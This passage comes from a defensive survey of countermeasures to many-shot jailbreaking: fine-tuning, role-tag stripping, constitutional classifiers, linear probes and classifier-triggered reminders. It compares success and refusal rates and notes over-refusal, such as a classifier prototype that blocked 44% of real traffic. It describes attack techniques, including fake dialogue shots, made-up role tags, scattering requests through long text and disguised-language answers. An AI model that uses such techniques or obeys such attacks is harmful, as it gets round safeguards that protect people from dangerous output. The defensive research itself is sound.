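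Anil and colleagues measured only the attack success rate for the warnings, so their effect on C and α is unknown. They judged fine-tuning mainly by whether it changed the exponent α, which is a harder test than keeping the success rate low up to 205 shots. The fine-tuned models might have done well on the easier test too. Even without a defense, Claude 2.0 answered only 4% to 18% of the harmful questions at 32 shots, depending on the category, so a fine-tuned model could plausibly have had a success rate near zero at 30 shots. The 2% is therefore not evidence that warnings work better than fine-tuning at the same prompt length.

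### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery later got a much better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. These included attacks of up to 49 shots with harmful answers and up to 65 with insults. Each attack ended with a proper reply, and the model was trained only on that reply. The other examples were normal conversations and number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

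Half of the attacks used disguised role tags. Role tags mark which text in a chat comes from the user and which from the assistant. A company that hosts a model can strip the real tags from a user's text, which is another way of changing the prompt, but an attacker can then make up new ones. Ackerman and Panickssery wanted the model to recognize the attack whether it used real or made-up tags.

They tested 100 attacks from each of four datasets and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies. The shares of inappropriate replies, averaged over the two judges, were:

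| Test set | No defense | Role tags removed | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The prompts had 48 shots, except those from the third source, which had 28. In the columns with role tags removed, the attacker used made-up tags instead.

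Removing the tags alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but most of the insults still got through. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this worked so well partly because a small model can't make sense of unfamiliar tags, and they expect it to help less on larger models. The Anthropic results support this, since changing the format of the dialogues didn't weaken the attack on Claude 2.0.

Fine-tuning worked on all four datasets and also changed the slope. On three of them, the curve became flat or rose slightly, so extra shots no longer helped the attacker. On the fourth, which contained harmful questions from the same source as the training data, it still sloped downward. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks on those questions would start to succeed at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length, but Llama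 3.1 accepts up to 128,000, so they could have tested an attack that long.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the disguised tags, and report that without them the training didn't generalize beyond its own data. Prompt length could be just as important. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the protection extended to attacks longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested at lengths the training had covered. The two results could both be right if fine-tuning keeps added shots from strengthening an attack, but only up to about the length of the training attacks. A developer would then have to train on very long prompts, which is possible but takes a lot of compute.

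Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on prompts in which a safe reply follows unsafe examples. According to its 2024 technical report, this neutralized attacks of up to 256 shots, with little or no increase in false refusals. That is hard to reconcile with the 45% in the table for Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the family of models the report covers. The training may have worked better on the larger models or on Meta's own test questions. Either way, a developer's report that it has fixed the problem is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders.

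### What fine-tuning did to other abilities

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse too much, as MUSE did in the comparison with SafeEnd. Ackerman and Panickssery did not find this problem. Their model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful than the original model did, and it was at least as good at refusing 200 harmful requests.

They also checked in-context learning, the ability that seemed most at risk. They showed the model up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of ones and zeros with a string of the words "odds" and "evens", and then asked it to convert a new string without any instructions. Both versions did about equally well. This evidence against the warnings is better than any that anyone has for them, although one artificial puzzle can't represent every use of a long prompt full of examples.

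On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, well within the range of chance. The one clear drawback was in style. When the judges compared replies side by side in long, friendly conversations, they preferred the original model 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned one 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. The judges rated both models' replies as equally appropriate when they saw them one at a time, so the difference in style probably matters little for safety, but users might notice it.

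This is good evidence that fine-tuning can do more than delay the attack, though it comes from one small model and from two researchers, one of whom co-wrote the Anthropic paper. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, which adding a warning doesn't.

### Classifiers that block the exchange

A classifier doesn't need the model itself to resist the shots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic with two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway through.

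The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Explaining high-school chemistry is fine, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't. The team used language models to generate training examples from the rules, and also translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples with known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on all these examples.

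The output classifier seems well suited to many-shot jailbreaking, which Sharma and colleagues list among the attacks it mitigates. Its only input is the reply, so the invented dialogues can't influence it, no matter how many there are. A warning in the prompt goes to the same model as the dialogues, so its effect has to outweigh theirs.

The researchers tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was built and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful strategies, which mostly involved rewording questions to seem innocent or getting the model to write very long answers that scored well. The warnings had no comparable test.

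But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a varied set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The human attackers did not target this version, so its figure of under 5%, like the 2% for the warnings, comes from a fixed set of attacks.

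In a separate comparison, 14% of a sample of prompts from the human attackers succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier, which checks the prompt, cut this to 2%, and also adding the output classifier, which checks the reply, cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

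### A cheaper system in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

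The team solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This takes more compute, so they added a lighter first check. In the final system, that check is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses activations the model has already computed to look for signs of harm. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to block.

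The table compares the designs, with compute measured relative to the older one. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
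| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most impressive result. The 2025 version added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model. If the older design added the same amount, the final one would add less than 1%.

The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop didn't come from the new architecture. The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single case. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 such jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

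In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward program did get them from the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These classifiers refuse very few ordinary requests partly because they cover so little. Most of the questions in Anthropic's many-shot tests, such as those about deception or discrimination, fall outside their rules. A warning in the prompt applies to anything the model has learned to refuse. A classifier that broad would have to make many more borderline decisions and would probably refuse more harmless requests.

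### Classifiers that trigger a reminder

A classifier can also decide which prompts should get a warning, which would match the "classification and modification" in Anthropic's 2024 announcement. Anthropic now does something like this in its consumer apps. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic tells the model that it may receive reminders or warnings when a user's message "has triggered a classifier" or meets some other condition. The prompt lists six of these messages, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations. The same list appears in a September prompt on Anthropic's German documentation page, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

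Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, the position that worked best for SafeEnd. The reminder is meant to help Claude keep following its instructions as a conversation grows. Users could abuse such a system by writing fake reminders, so both prompts tell Claude that real ones never loosen its restrictions and that it should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, even if the text claims to come from Anthropic.

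This confirms that Anthropic combines the two methods, but not that it uses them against many-shot jailbreaking. None of the six names refers to the attack, and the prompts don't include the reminders' wording or any success rates. The prompts also apply only to the apps, while the plain form of the attack required the API.

Anthropic also uses a classifier's decision to choose which model answers. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less biology knowledge, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This limits the harm from a missed attack and still gives a user with a legitimate question some answer.

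*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which adds a short instruction after each response asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be high for blocking users but is more tolerable for choosing conversations to review. Self-assessment can help Anthropic find people who use many-shot jailbreaking, but it happens too late to withhold the answer. A long attack might also distort the assessment, because the model making it has just read all the shots.
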